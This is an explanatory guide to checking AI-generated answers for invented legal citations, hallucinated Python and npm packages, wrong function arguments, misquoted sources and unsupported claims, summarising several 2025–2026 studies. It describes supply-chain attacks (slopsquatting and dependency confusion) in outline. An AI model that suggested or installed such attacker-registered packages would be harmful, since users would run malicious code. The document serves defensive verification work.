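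In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the quoted passages or did not support the argument. The court warned that lawyers who gave it false material risked contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines had not deterred others.

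Citations from specialised research software still need checking. Neralla and colleagues cite a study that found invented citations in answers from commercial legal tools, even though the tools search a case database before answering and their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. The Californian court ruled that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a brief, whatever its source. A checking assistant can suggest which cases to open first, but under that ruling the lawyer still has to open all of them.

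## Checking package names and function calls

An assistant can check the package names in an answer against a public registry, which lists packages that anyone can install. It can also check the function calls against the functions those packages contain.

Suppose the clinic manager asks for a shorter script and mentions that her booking file separates its columns with semicolons. The model returns five lines:

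```python
import pandas as pd
from visitstats import clean_status
visits = pd.read_csv("bookings.csv", separator=";")
visits["status"] = clean_status(visits["status"])
print(visits.groupby("weekday").size())
```

The assistant can run four checks on this script. The order matters, because running code from an unknown package is dangerous.

| Check | Result for the five lines | What can still be wrong |
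|---|---|---|
| Does each package exist in the registry? | pandas passes; so does visitstats, if the registry has it | The package may be unrelated or malicious |
| Does the installed version contain each function? | `read_csv`, `groupby` and `size` pass; `clean_status` depends on the package | The manager may have another version |
| Do the arguments fit? | `read_csv` fails, because pandas calls this argument `sep` | The file may lack a column that the script needs |
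| Does the code run? | With `sep`, it runs if the file has both columns | The result may be wrong |

The assistant finds the names by turning the text into a *syntax tree*, as Python does before it runs a program. In the tree, the third line is an assignment with a function call on its right side. The call has one plain argument, the file name, and one named argument, `separator`. The first line makes `pd` a short name for pandas, so the assistant looks for `read_csv` in pandas.

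A plain text search is much less reliable. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks the model for new code whenever a checker flags a package. The first version searched the whole answer with a text pattern and mistook words such as "github" and "python" in English sentences for package names. The agent gave up on 55 of 70 prompts (79%). A later version used syntax trees and looked only inside code blocks, and it gave up on 33 of 58 (57%).

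### Looking up a package

The assistant skips modules that come with Python, such as `json`, and looks up each remaining name on PyPI. PyPI is a complete registry of public Python packages, so a 404 is much stronger evidence that a package doesn't exist than an empty search is that a paper doesn't exist.

A lookup can still fail for technical reasons. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) queried each registry by two independent methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all four replies were 404s, and as unknown if the two methods disagreed. An assistant working alongside a reader can send both queries at once, but it can't wait 12 hours for a second round.

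The assistant also needs to check whether the name appears in an import line or an install command, because the name a program imports may differ from the name a user installs. For example, the package opencv-python is imported as `cv2`, and PyYAML is imported as `yaml`. For an import line, the assistant should find which package supplies the module and then look up that package. For an install command such as `pip install cv2`, it should look up the exact name given, because that is what pip will fetch.

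### How often models invent packages

Churilov gave 39,969 programming questions to each of five models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The questions came from a 2024 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. Half were for Python and half for JavaScript, whose main package registry is npm. Churilov extracted package names from the install commands and import lines in the answers. Version 4 of his study, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions.

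| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refused or gave no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, largely because nearly a third of its replies contained no code. In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2% per mention and open models 21.7%. In the new test, the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. But the lowest rate in 2026 is practically the same as the lowest in 2024, which was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6%.

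How often models invent package names depends heavily on the question. Churilov found invented names in 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions for questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and in 4.8% to 5.4% for questions that a model had written. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost none in 1,134 pieces of code by six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were working on tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that mostly requires well-known libraries. A manager who asks for help with pandas is therefore less likely to be given an invented name than one who asks for a package that works with a rare booking system.

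Asking a second model whether a package exists is a weak check, since it may have learned the same wrong name. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. In Raj and Sahu's test, a larger model from the same family took over when the first one failed, and the checker flagged the larger model's packages too in 71 of 85 cases.

### False alarms in the count

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 shared names. When he went back to the stored data and applied the old method, he got 139. Of these, 26 came only from correct import lines whose module name differs from the package name, 5 belonged to packages that already existed, 1 was an extraction error, and 3 remain unknown. Removing all of these leaves 104.

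Individual models' figures also changed. The old method had flagged 1,394 package mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of those, 189 were import names of real packages, and 51 were real packages missing from the old list, which dated from before the test. So about one flag in six was a false alarm on a real package. A programmer using the same program to check code would have repeatedly seen correct imports flagged as invented.

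Some false alarms probably remain. Churilov's table of import names covers about 1,157 modules, so rarer ones still count as invented. He also applied this correction only to Python. Four of the 16 shared npm names begin with `@ember/`, and they account for 148 of the 209 mentions. In the blog post *Slopsquatting*, the developer Schipper (2026) points out that these names are valid imports in the web framework Ember, which supplies them through its main package. They are wrong only when a model tells someone to install them separately.

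### When an invented name exists

An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names of any packages it suggests that don't exist, and register a malicious package under one of those names. When the model later suggests the same name to a programmer, the programmer who installs it gets the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*, from "slop", a word for careless AI output, and "typosquatting", the registration of misspelt names.

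Registering a package name is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. Attackers also benefit when a model repeats an invented name. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that when Spracklen and colleagues asked the same question ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

Invented names can also spread without an attacker. The security company Aikido traced the npm name `react-codeshift` to one upload of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. A model had apparently merged two real names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files, and the name ended up in 237 code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). An Aikido researcher registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could.

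Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. He didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Most invented names are still harmless because trying to install them fails, but the few that someone has registered pass an existence check.

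Of the 179 flags Raj and Sahu report, 89 were on package names missing from PyPI and 90 were on names that PyPI had. A program called a *classifier* flagged those 90 because their registry entries looked suspicious. The main model they tested was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and many of their prompts deliberately invited it to invent packages.

Up to 54 of the 90 flags may be false alarms of the kind that Churilov removed from his study, which weakens the finding. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of them, and `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` for the other 18. All six are the correct import names of well-known packages. For example, `import tabula` loads the package tabula-py. Raj and Sahu's checker translates import names into package names only after a 404, so that an attacker who registers `cv2` doesn't benefit from opencv-python's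 reputation. It can therefore flag correct imports whenever an unrelated package has the same name. The exact number of false alarms is unclear because Raj and Sahu don't separate imports from install commands in these counts.

The same names are wrong in an install command. On 2 September 2026, Schipper looked up four of them on PyPI and all four existed, so a reviewer who checks only that the package exists would miss that it is the wrong one. `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, so it won't help someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files. `haystack` searches the memory of running programs, but a programmer who asks an AI model for it probably wants `haystack-ai`, a toolkit for language-model applications.

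### Age, downloads and maintainers

A package's registry entry can help show whether it is the right one. Hillah and colleagues' program uses registry data to assign a probability that a name is invented or belongs to a malicious package. A name missing from PyPI gets 98%. A package less than 180 days old gets 40% if it has had only one release, 30% if the author field is empty, and 25% if its description is empty or a single word. If several apply, the program uses the highest number.

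The numbers for existing packages are the researchers' own guesses, and the program revises them as people report what they found. Each guess starts as if it came from ten earlier cases, *a* bad and *b* harmless. After *s* more bad cases and *f* more harmless ones, the estimate is

> (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

The 30% estimate for an empty author field starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 7. If the next 20 such packages all turn out harmless, the estimate falls to 3/30, or 10%. A company could ask a person to look at packages above one threshold, such as 20%, and automatically block those above a much higher one.

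In Hillah and colleagues' test, these signals raised ten flags that a plain lookup would not have raised. All ten were for two real packages, and the researchers don't claim that either is malicious. The test counts a name as invented only if PyPI lacks it. Every flag on an existing package is therefore a false alarm by definition, so the test can't show whether the signals find dangerous packages.

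Raj and Sahu's classifier used ten features, but two of them, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, supplied 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule using only those two did just as well, though each test set contained at most 12 invented names. They warn that small genuine packages can look suspicious because PyPI's public interface usually hides maintainers, and that new genuine packages may look suspicious for months.

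A high download count is weak evidence that a package is legitimate. Root.cz describes an experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`, and it had more than 30,000 downloads within three months.

Checking a package's age helps catch a recently published malicious package, but not an old package with a misleading name, such as `tabula`. For old packages like this, it is better to show the reviewer the registry's description and last release date, such as "Formats text tables; last release 2012". If the answer recommends `tabula` for PDF files, she can then see the mistake at once.

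When a package passes the check, the result should apply only to the version the assistant examined. The Hacker News describes a fake spellchecker on PyPI whose first three versions contained malicious code but never ran it. The fourth, from 21 January 2026, ran the code as soon as a program imported the spellchecker.

### Functions and versions

Once the assistant has the right package, it can look for the function. It needs to check the version that the reviewer uses. Many projects record this in a *lock file*, which lists every installed package with its exact version. If the assistant can see only the chat, it can check the newest version and tell the reviewer that it did.

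Versions matter because many "invented" functions used to exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) lists `tf.Session()` among its examples of imaginary features. It was a standard call in version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow but is missing from version 2. The flag "TensorFlow 2 has no `Session`" is more informative than "hallucinated function", and it stays correct if the reviewer maintains an old system that uses version 1.

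The assistant should find the functions by reading the package's files, not by importing it, because importing a Python or JavaScript package runs code inside it. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages infected a computer when they were imported, and they had no installation script that could have revealed them.

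### Argument names and types

The third check compares each call with the function's *signature*, the list of arguments it accepts. A *type checker* does this without running the code. It works out what kind of value each name holds and tests whether the operations on it are possible. In the clinic script, it infers that `visits` is a table because `read_csv` returns one, and it confirms that tables have a `groupby` function. It also finds that `read_csv` has no argument called `separator`.

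The type checker gets this information from annotations in the package or from *type stubs*, separate files that list each function's arguments and types but not its code. If visitstats has neither, the checker usually treats the result of `clean_status` as a value of any type. It then can't warn about anything the script does with that value, and the lack of warnings looks the same as a pass. The assistant should therefore report such calls as unknown.

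This is harder in Python than in languages that require programmers to declare types, because the type of a value can depend on what happens while the program runs. For example, averaging one column of a pandas table gives a different type of result from averaging two columns. And no type checker can determine whether `bookings.csv` has a column called "weekday", because the column names are in the manager's file.

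### What static analysis catches

*Static analysis* means checking code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested three kinds of static analysis in April 2026, on code by Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The tasks came from DS-1000, which covers seven data-science libraries, Odex, which covers 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench, which covers 139. They counted a library hallucination when the code stopped because of a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a type error, such as an argument that the function doesn't accept.

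Two of their tools, Mypy and Pyright, are ordinary type checkers. The third is a *grammar*, a set of rules for which strings of text are allowed. They built it automatically from the short descriptions inside each library, so after `np.` it accepts only names that appear in NumPy's descriptions. For comparison, they also asked OpenAI's o3-mini model whether the code would run.

The table gives the share of library hallucinations that each method flagged, from the lowest to the highest of the six models.

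| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright did best overall, but its flags were often wrong. Only 28% to 34% of the BigCodeBench answers it flagged from the three larger models failed when run. A reviewer would have investigated about two harmless answers for every faulty one.

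The grammar wrongly rejected `tf.int32`, a real TensorFlow type, because the descriptions don't mention it. It also accepted an invented argument of `CountVectorizer`, a tool in the scikit-learn library, because the code imported the tool directly and so didn't write the library's name before it.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues then read about 200 hallucinations from each benchmark. They noted whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code, whether the warning identified the actual fault, and whether any static method could plausibly have found it.

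| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Possible to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is their upper bound for static analysis. It depends on human judgement, though two people who separately labelled a third of the sample mostly agreed. The gap between the first two columns matters more to a reviewer today. For more than half of the flagged hallucinations on BigCodeBench, the warning was about something else, so a reviewer might fix what it described and leave the hallucination in place.

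Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that some errors beyond the upper bound depend on the data, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. Others came from unclear requests. A task might say "dataset" without specifying a pandas table or a NumPy array, and the model would choose the wrong one. In other cases, the benchmark's own tests were at fault. Unclear tasks and faulty tests account for about 52% of the BigCodeBench sample, so its low upper bound is mostly due to the benchmark.

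The models in this study are old, and newer ones probably make fewer of the simple errors that type checkers catch best, so the detection rates may be too high for code written in late 2026.

### An index of the official documentation

A type checker works best with a complete program, but an answer often contains only a fragment. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) checks fragments against an index built from Android's official specification. The index lists the methods, or functions, that belong to each class of object, including those the class inherits from other classes.

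In one example, a model wrote code for sound settings that creates a `Builder` object and calls several methods on it in a chain. One of them, `setStreamType`, belongs to a different class. The checking program looks up the type of the first object in the chain and checks that this type has the next method. It then uses the type that method returns to check the next call. It flags `setStreamType` because it finds no such method for a `Builder`. It also flags the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which appears nowhere in the index.

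An April 2026 test of the program used 51 tasks that required replacing an outdated Android function. Two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, did each task, and 47 of the 102 results contained a hallucination. The program caught 73% of the faulty results from Qwen2.5 and 90% of those from Codestral, with no false alarms. GPT-5-mini, which judged the same code from memory, caught 67% and 56% respectively, and a third to a half of its flags were wrong.

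The program raised no false alarms, but only 55 results were free of hallucinations, so its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. Android is also a favourable case, because it has a complete official specification and the code was in Java, where programmers declare most types. The program missed calls with the right name but the wrong argument types. It also had trouble with *callbacks*, functions that the programmer writes for Android to call later.

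### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

The last check is to run the code. The assistant should do this only after the package checks, and in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no access to the reviewer's files, passwords or network. The clinic script needs a booking file to run, so the assistant has to make up a small one.

Running the code finds errors that static analysis can't, such as a missing column, but only in the parts of the program that run. It also doesn't show whether the result is right. On DS-1000, 77% of GPT-4's answers ran without an error, but only 48% passed the tests. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair the faulty code using Pyright's warnings, the share that ran without an error rose to 82%, but the share that passed rose by only one percentage point.

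The clinic script has this problem. Once `separator` becomes `sep`, all five lines can run, but the last line counts every visit, including the ones patients kept, because the shorter version left out the original script's step of selecting missed visits. The assistant could discover this by running the script on a made-up file in which one of three Monday patients missed a visit. The script would print 3 instead of 1. To set up that test, the assistant has to understand from the manager's request that she wants to count missed visits.

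Even the original script might mislead her. If Monday has twice as many appointments as Friday, it will probably have more missed visits too, so the manager may need the share of appointments missed rather than the count.

Experts can make these mistakes too. Tileria and colleagues write that the correct Android code would call `setUsage` with a constant such as `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`. In Android's documentation, that constant belongs to a different method, `setContentType`. Both methods accept integers, so the code would pass a check of names and types. But it would label music as a voice call, because that is what the constant's value, 2, means in `setUsage`.

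### Calls to web services

Some code sends instructions to a service on another computer. Suppose the model proposes this request to a company that sends text messages for clinics:

```
POST /v1/messages
{"to": "+00 555 0142", "text": "Your visit is on Tuesday at 9.",
 "send_at": "2026-11-02T09:00", "repeat": "weekly"}
```

Many services publish a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the requests they accept. OpenAPI, a common format, lists each address, the allowed methods (such as GET, or POST for submitting data), and the name and type of every field. The assistant can check the request against the schema without contacting the service, and find a wrong address, a missing field, or text in a field that requires a number.

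Schema validation may not find an invented field. JSON Schema, the standard that OpenAPI uses to describe fields, allows extra fields unless the schema forbids them. If this service has no `repeat` field, the request may still pass validation, and the service may ignore the instruction to repeat the message. The assistant should therefore list fields that the schema doesn't define, even when the request passes validation.

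The schema also can't show whether the telephone number belongs to the right patient or which time zone the service will use for nine o'clock.

Some services offer a *dry run*, which checks a request without carrying it out. Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, can run its normal checks on a request and stop before saving any change. Amazon's EC2, which rents out servers, has a `DryRun` setting that tests whether the user has permission to make a request. If the user does, EC2 returns an error code named `DryRunOperation`, so an assistant that treats every error code as a failure would wrongly flag requests that passed the check.

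The assistant should use a dry run only if the service documents one. If it adds a `dry_run` field to a request and the service doesn't support that field, the service may ignore it and send the message.

For the same reason, the assistant must not send the real request to test it. The patient would receive a text before the manager had approved it, and nobody could take it back. If the connection failed after the service had accepted the request, a retry might send a second text. Requests for payments, deletions or bookings carry similar risks. By convention, GET requests only read data, but some services don't follow this, and even reading can cost money or expose private records.

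A test account with invented patients and no connection to the telephone network is safer, if the service provides one. Without a test account or a dry run, the assistant can report that the request fits the schema and that it doesn't know whether the service would accept it.

### Private code and old documentation

Public registries don't list a company's internal packages. Schipper looked up all 34 package names his coding agents had proposed to install in August 2026. Only one returned a 404, a package he had written himself and never published. An assistant should therefore search the project's own files and any private registry first. If it has no access to them, it should mark a name missing from PyPI as "unknown".

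An attacker can get a package manager to silently install a public package in place of an internal one with the same name. Churilov recalls a 2021 demonstration of this attack, known as *dependency confusion*. An assistant that finds an internal name on PyPI should therefore check which source the project is set to use. It should also avoid sending internal names to outside services without permission, since the names can reveal what a company is working on.

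For internal functions, the assistant can build an index from the company's source code, much as Tileria and colleagues did from Android's specification. Source code is usually a better record than documentation, which may describe a newer version, omit working functions or keep examples that stopped working years ago. The writer model may have learned from those same examples, and checking its answer against an outdated manual would then confirm its mistake.

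An index of the installed version avoids that error, but the result can become outdated. The functions that Tileria and colleagues asked the models to replace were still in Android but were marked as *deprecated*, meaning that programmers should stop using them. A call to such a function passes every check today but may fail after the next update, so the assistant should show the deprecation notice beside the passing result.

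## Checking quotations and stated facts

Most of the clinic answer is ordinary prose, which no registry or type checker can test. Quotations are the easiest part to check, because the assistant only has to compare two pieces of text. Paraphrased claims are harder, because someone or something has to judge whether the source supports them. Facts without a source are harder still, because the assistant must first find something to compare them with.

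### Finding the quoted words

According to the clinic answer, the ministry's guidance tells clinics to "give the date, the place and one way to cancel, and leave out the reason for the visit". To check this, the assistant fetches the linked page and extracts its text without the menus and formatting code. It then *normalises* the text and the quotation, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as curly versus straight quotation marks, double spaces, or hyphens that split a word at the end of a line. It then searches the text for the quotation.

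Normalising can go too far. A program that deletes all punctuation turns "1.5%" into "15" and will match it with the wrong figure.

Writers often shorten a quotation and mark the gap with three dots. The assistant should split the quotation at the dots and search the page for each piece. The pieces should appear in the same order and fairly close together.

Models also leave words out of quotations without marking the gap. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions and answers about Canadian law, reports that the model Nemotron often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the subparagraph that applied, skipping the text between them. Such a quotation can be legally sound, but a plain search would report it as fabricated. *GRACE* therefore sorts quotations into six tiers and removes questions whose quotations fall into the last two.

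| Tier | What the search finds in the act |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same characters |
| Normalised | The same text, ignoring spacing and marks for emphasis |
| Cleaned | The same text, also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation |
| Assembled | Separate fragments, each of them word for word |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments |
| Unsupported | Less than that |

Quotations in the "assembled" tier need care because they can join fragments of a page in a way that changes its meaning. For example, a model might quote "Clinics may not text patients who have opted out" as "Clinics may text patients", leaving out the word "not". An assistant should give these quotations their own mark and show the reviewer the missing words.

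Another method is to search for short fragments of the quotation. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for echoes of the King James Bible in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, and checked the Bible quotations by searching the full text for four-word fragments of each. This is a good way to find a passage in a long text, but a few matching fragments don't prove the quotation is accurate. The ministry's advice has 18 words, which make 15 overlapping four-word fragments. If the model had written "leave in the reason" instead of "leave out the reason", 11 of the 15 would still match. Once the assistant has found the passage, it should compare every word and highlight any that differ.

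If the search finds nothing, the verdict depends on how much of the source the assistant could read. A quotation that is missing from the full text of a court opinion fails the check. Such a search would have exposed the invented quotations in the Noland v. Land of the Free brief before the lawyer filed it. If a paywall hides half of an article, or the quotation is a translation, the verdict is "unknown".

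### Exact words with the opposite meaning

Suppose the ministry's page contains this paragraph:

> Until 2022 we told clinics to give the date, the place and one way to cancel, and leave out the reason for the visit. Clinics should no longer do this, because patients with several appointments were cancelling the wrong one.

The quotation in the clinic answer matches this page word for word, so it passes every version of the search. But the ministry has withdrawn the advice, and the answer presents it as current. An assistant can easily reduce this risk by showing the sentences around the quotation. The clinic manager would see the mistake as soon as she read the sentence after it.

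The text around a quotation also shows who said it. A newspaper article may quote a patients' group that disagrees with the ministry, and a model may then attribute the group's view to the ministry. The assistant should therefore check the speaker's name as well as the words.

Page numbers raise a similar problem in law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether an American court citation supports the sentence before it. In the stricter of two versions, the model must first confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited pages, and reject the citation if they don't, however relevant the case is. It must also judge those pages rather than the case in general, and must not accept a page merely because it deals with the right area of law. The prompt gives the example of a sentence that quotes a court on the duty to reconcile a jury's answers but cites a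 related page that lacks the quoted words. A text search could check for quoted words more reliably than a language model, so it makes sense to reserve the model for judging whether the pages support the sentence.

### Whether the source backs the claim

Human authors often cite sources that don't back their claims. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a program for checking scientific manuscripts, cites a 2017 review by Mogull that pooled 15 studies and found an error rate of 14.5%, plus or minus about four points. Researchers in this field call these "quotation errors", even when the author quotes nothing. In most of them, the source failed to back the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) cites an average of 25% for science journals. A checker that flags one in six claims in a model's answer may therefore be finding no more errors than it would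 in a journal.

Haan's own program uses a language model to judge whether a cited paper supports a claim. First, a language model removes reference marks and authors' names from the claim. The program then cuts the cited paper into overlapping pieces of 512 characters. It selects 15 pieces that are close to the claim in meaning and 15 that share its keywords, ranks them together, and keeps the best three. A second language model reads the claim and those three pieces, then returns a label, a confidence score, an explanation and the passages it relied on.

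Three pieces of 512 characters hold about 250 words, so the model judges a whole paper from roughly one paragraph. If Hale and Osei admit ten pages later that their trial left out patients without a mobile phone, the model will probably not be given that passage. The label "unsupported" means only that the three selected pieces don't back the claim.

The table gives the four labels with Haan's examples, slightly shortened.

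| Label | Claim | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The human genome contains approximately 20,000 protein-coding genes | Recent studies confirm about 20,000 |
| Partially supported | Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease | A reduction of up to 50% in some studies, with varying results |
| Unsupported | Drinking coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive |
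| Uncertain | Vitamin D supplements prevent all cases of osteoporosis | The effect varies with age, dose and earlier deficiency |

Careful people could disagree about these labels. The source on vitamin D contradicts the words "all cases", so "unsupported" would fit at least as well as "uncertain". The claims about exercise and coffee both exaggerate what their sources found and differ only in how much.

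*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) uses five labels instead of four for claims in the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. A claim is "clear" if a source states it directly, "vague" if the source is less precise, and "ambiguous" if the sources conflict. It is "incorrect" if a source contradicts it and "omitted" if no source mentions it. Haan puts both incorrect and omitted claims under "unsupported", but separating them helps a reviewer, because she should correct a contradicted claim, while an omitted one may only need a better source.

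A checker also needs a rule for claims that cite several sources. Haan's program judges each source separately, so when two papers together prove a claim but neither does alone, it can rate the claim "partially supported" twice. The prompt in the Google study avoids this by giving the model all the sources at once.

### How accurate the support judges are

Haan trained three small open models and tested them on 112 citations that GPT-4.1 had labelled. The middle-sized model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1's label for 66% of them. The largest did no better, and the smallest matched 50%. These figures measure only agreement with GPT-4.1, because nobody compared either the small models or GPT-4.1 with a human judge. Haan names this as a limitation.

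He also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses. The score assigns 3 to "supported", 2 to "partially supported", 1 to "unsupported" and 0 to "uncertain", and the penalty for a wrong label is its distance from the right one. A supported claim labeled "unsupported" therefore gets a smaller penalty than one labeled "uncertain". For a reviewer, the penalty should be larger, because a wrong "unsupported" label can lead her to delete a true sentence, while an "uncertain" label only leads her to check the source.

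In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) do compare their program with people, but on a different task. The program receives an excerpt from a computer-science paper with one citation removed and has to find the missing paper. Using the model DeepSeek-R1, it found the right paper for 68.1% of 130 excerpts, compared with 69.2% for humans. This result shows skill at searching, but not how well the program would judge a citation it is given.

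In a smaller test that bears more directly on support, Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge whether citations were right. It never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the right ones when it saw the cited paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. A checking assistant built this way would flag at least six of every ten right citations. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the field, which made it reject papers over small differences in terminology. A developer who tested the model only on wrong citations would have missed this problem, because it rejected all of them. Newer models probably do better.

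Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup (2025), a program that tests whether cited sources support the medical statements in a chatbot's answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, summarizes their finding that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve sources as they write.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source that supports a claim may still be inadequate for the reader's purpose. Its adequacy depends on the kind of study, its age, the people it covered and the publisher's standing. The trial by Hale and Osei may fully support the drop from 15% to 10% and still be a poor guide for a children's clinic, where parents receive the message. An assistant can at least show the reviewer the study's date and population.

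A cited paper can fully support a claim and still have been retracted. *sciwrite-lint* recommends looking up every cited DOI in the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries. This lookup needs no language model and does part of what a citator does for legal cases.

### Support is not origin

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use that source to write it. The model may write a sentence from what it learned in training, then search for a page that agrees and attach the link. The citation rightly passes the support check, because the reviewer wants to know whether there is evidence. But passing doesn't show how the model arrived at the sentence, so it is no reason to trust the next one, which may also come from training and have no source.

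Several papers often support the same claim, so an assistant shouldn't flag a citation just because it would have chosen another paper. When Choi and colleagues ran their program with the model Kimi-K2, the program's first suggestion matched the original author's citation 60% of the time. The figure rose to 72% when they also counted alternatives that human experts judged to be equally good or better evidence, though the experts agreed with each other in only 73% of their judgements.

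Conversely, a model sometimes invents a claim and cites a real page that doesn't contain it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through AI-Q, a research system in which several AI agents pass material to one another. In one case, a note-taking agent invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's Kubernetes service, including command options that aren't in the documentation, and cited the real documentation page. The agent that combines the notes then rewrote the procedure as a vaguer, more cautious claim.

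The notes fully supported that final claim, so a checker comparing the report with the notes would have passed it. The assistant has to check the claim against the original page.

### Facts without a source

About half of the stated facts in the clinic answer have no citation. One is in the sentence "It also helps to sign the message with the clinic's name, because patients tend to ignore messages from unknown numbers." The usual procedure has four steps:

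1. Split the sentence into single claims, here "signing the message helps" and "patients tend to ignore messages from unknown numbers".
2. Make each claim self-contained. The first becomes "Signing a text-message reminder with the clinic's name reduces missed appointments".
3. Search the web for each claim.
4. Have a model judge whether the results support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

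*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies the same idea to medicine, on the grounds that earlier methods did not check, trace and correct each claim in a long answer. Google DeepMind's assistant for raters also works on individual claims.

Splitting a statement into separate claims makes the search easier but can change the meaning. In the example, splitting removes the word "because". Both claims could be true even if signing the message helps for some other reason, so checking each claim separately doesn't check the link between them.

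Losing a qualification when splitting a sentence into claims does more damage. The clinic answer includes the statement that Lindqvist "interviewed 840 people who had missed a visit, and about half of them had forgotten it". A careless split produces the claim "About half of patients forget their visit", which leaves out that these people had all missed a visit. If patients miss 14% of appointments and forget half of those, they forget about 7% of all appointments. The original sentence may be true, but the assistant looks up a claim that is far from true, and the reviewer sees a flag on the original sentence.

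Haan's program deliberately removes attributions, which changes the meaning of a claim. For example, it turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". A later study that found 10% would count against the shortened sentence but not the original, which only reports what Smith et al. found.

The simplest remedy is to show the judging model the original sentence next to the claim. Before searching, the assistant can also ask a model whether the claim leaves out a condition, a group of people or a word such as "may" from the original sentence.

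Search results may include ten websites that repeat one mistaken press release, and a search for a popular myth will find many pages that repeat it. The judge therefore needs to find out where each page got its information, which is harder than comparing two sentences.

### How much searching helps

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much external validation tools help AI annotators, which are models that choose the better of two answers. For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each question, and the researchers put errors into one of them. The annotator had to choose the one without the added errors. With tools, it could split both answers into claims and search the web for each claim. A second test used difficult programming problems, and the tool ran the code.

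| Test | Annotator | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Difficult programming | Detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The detailed prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, includes an instruction to write one's own answer before comparing the two. On the factual test, it raised the result by 15 points without any searching, nearly as much as the 18 points that searching added to the simple prompt. Someone who compared the search tool only with the simple prompt would greatly overestimate what searching contributes.

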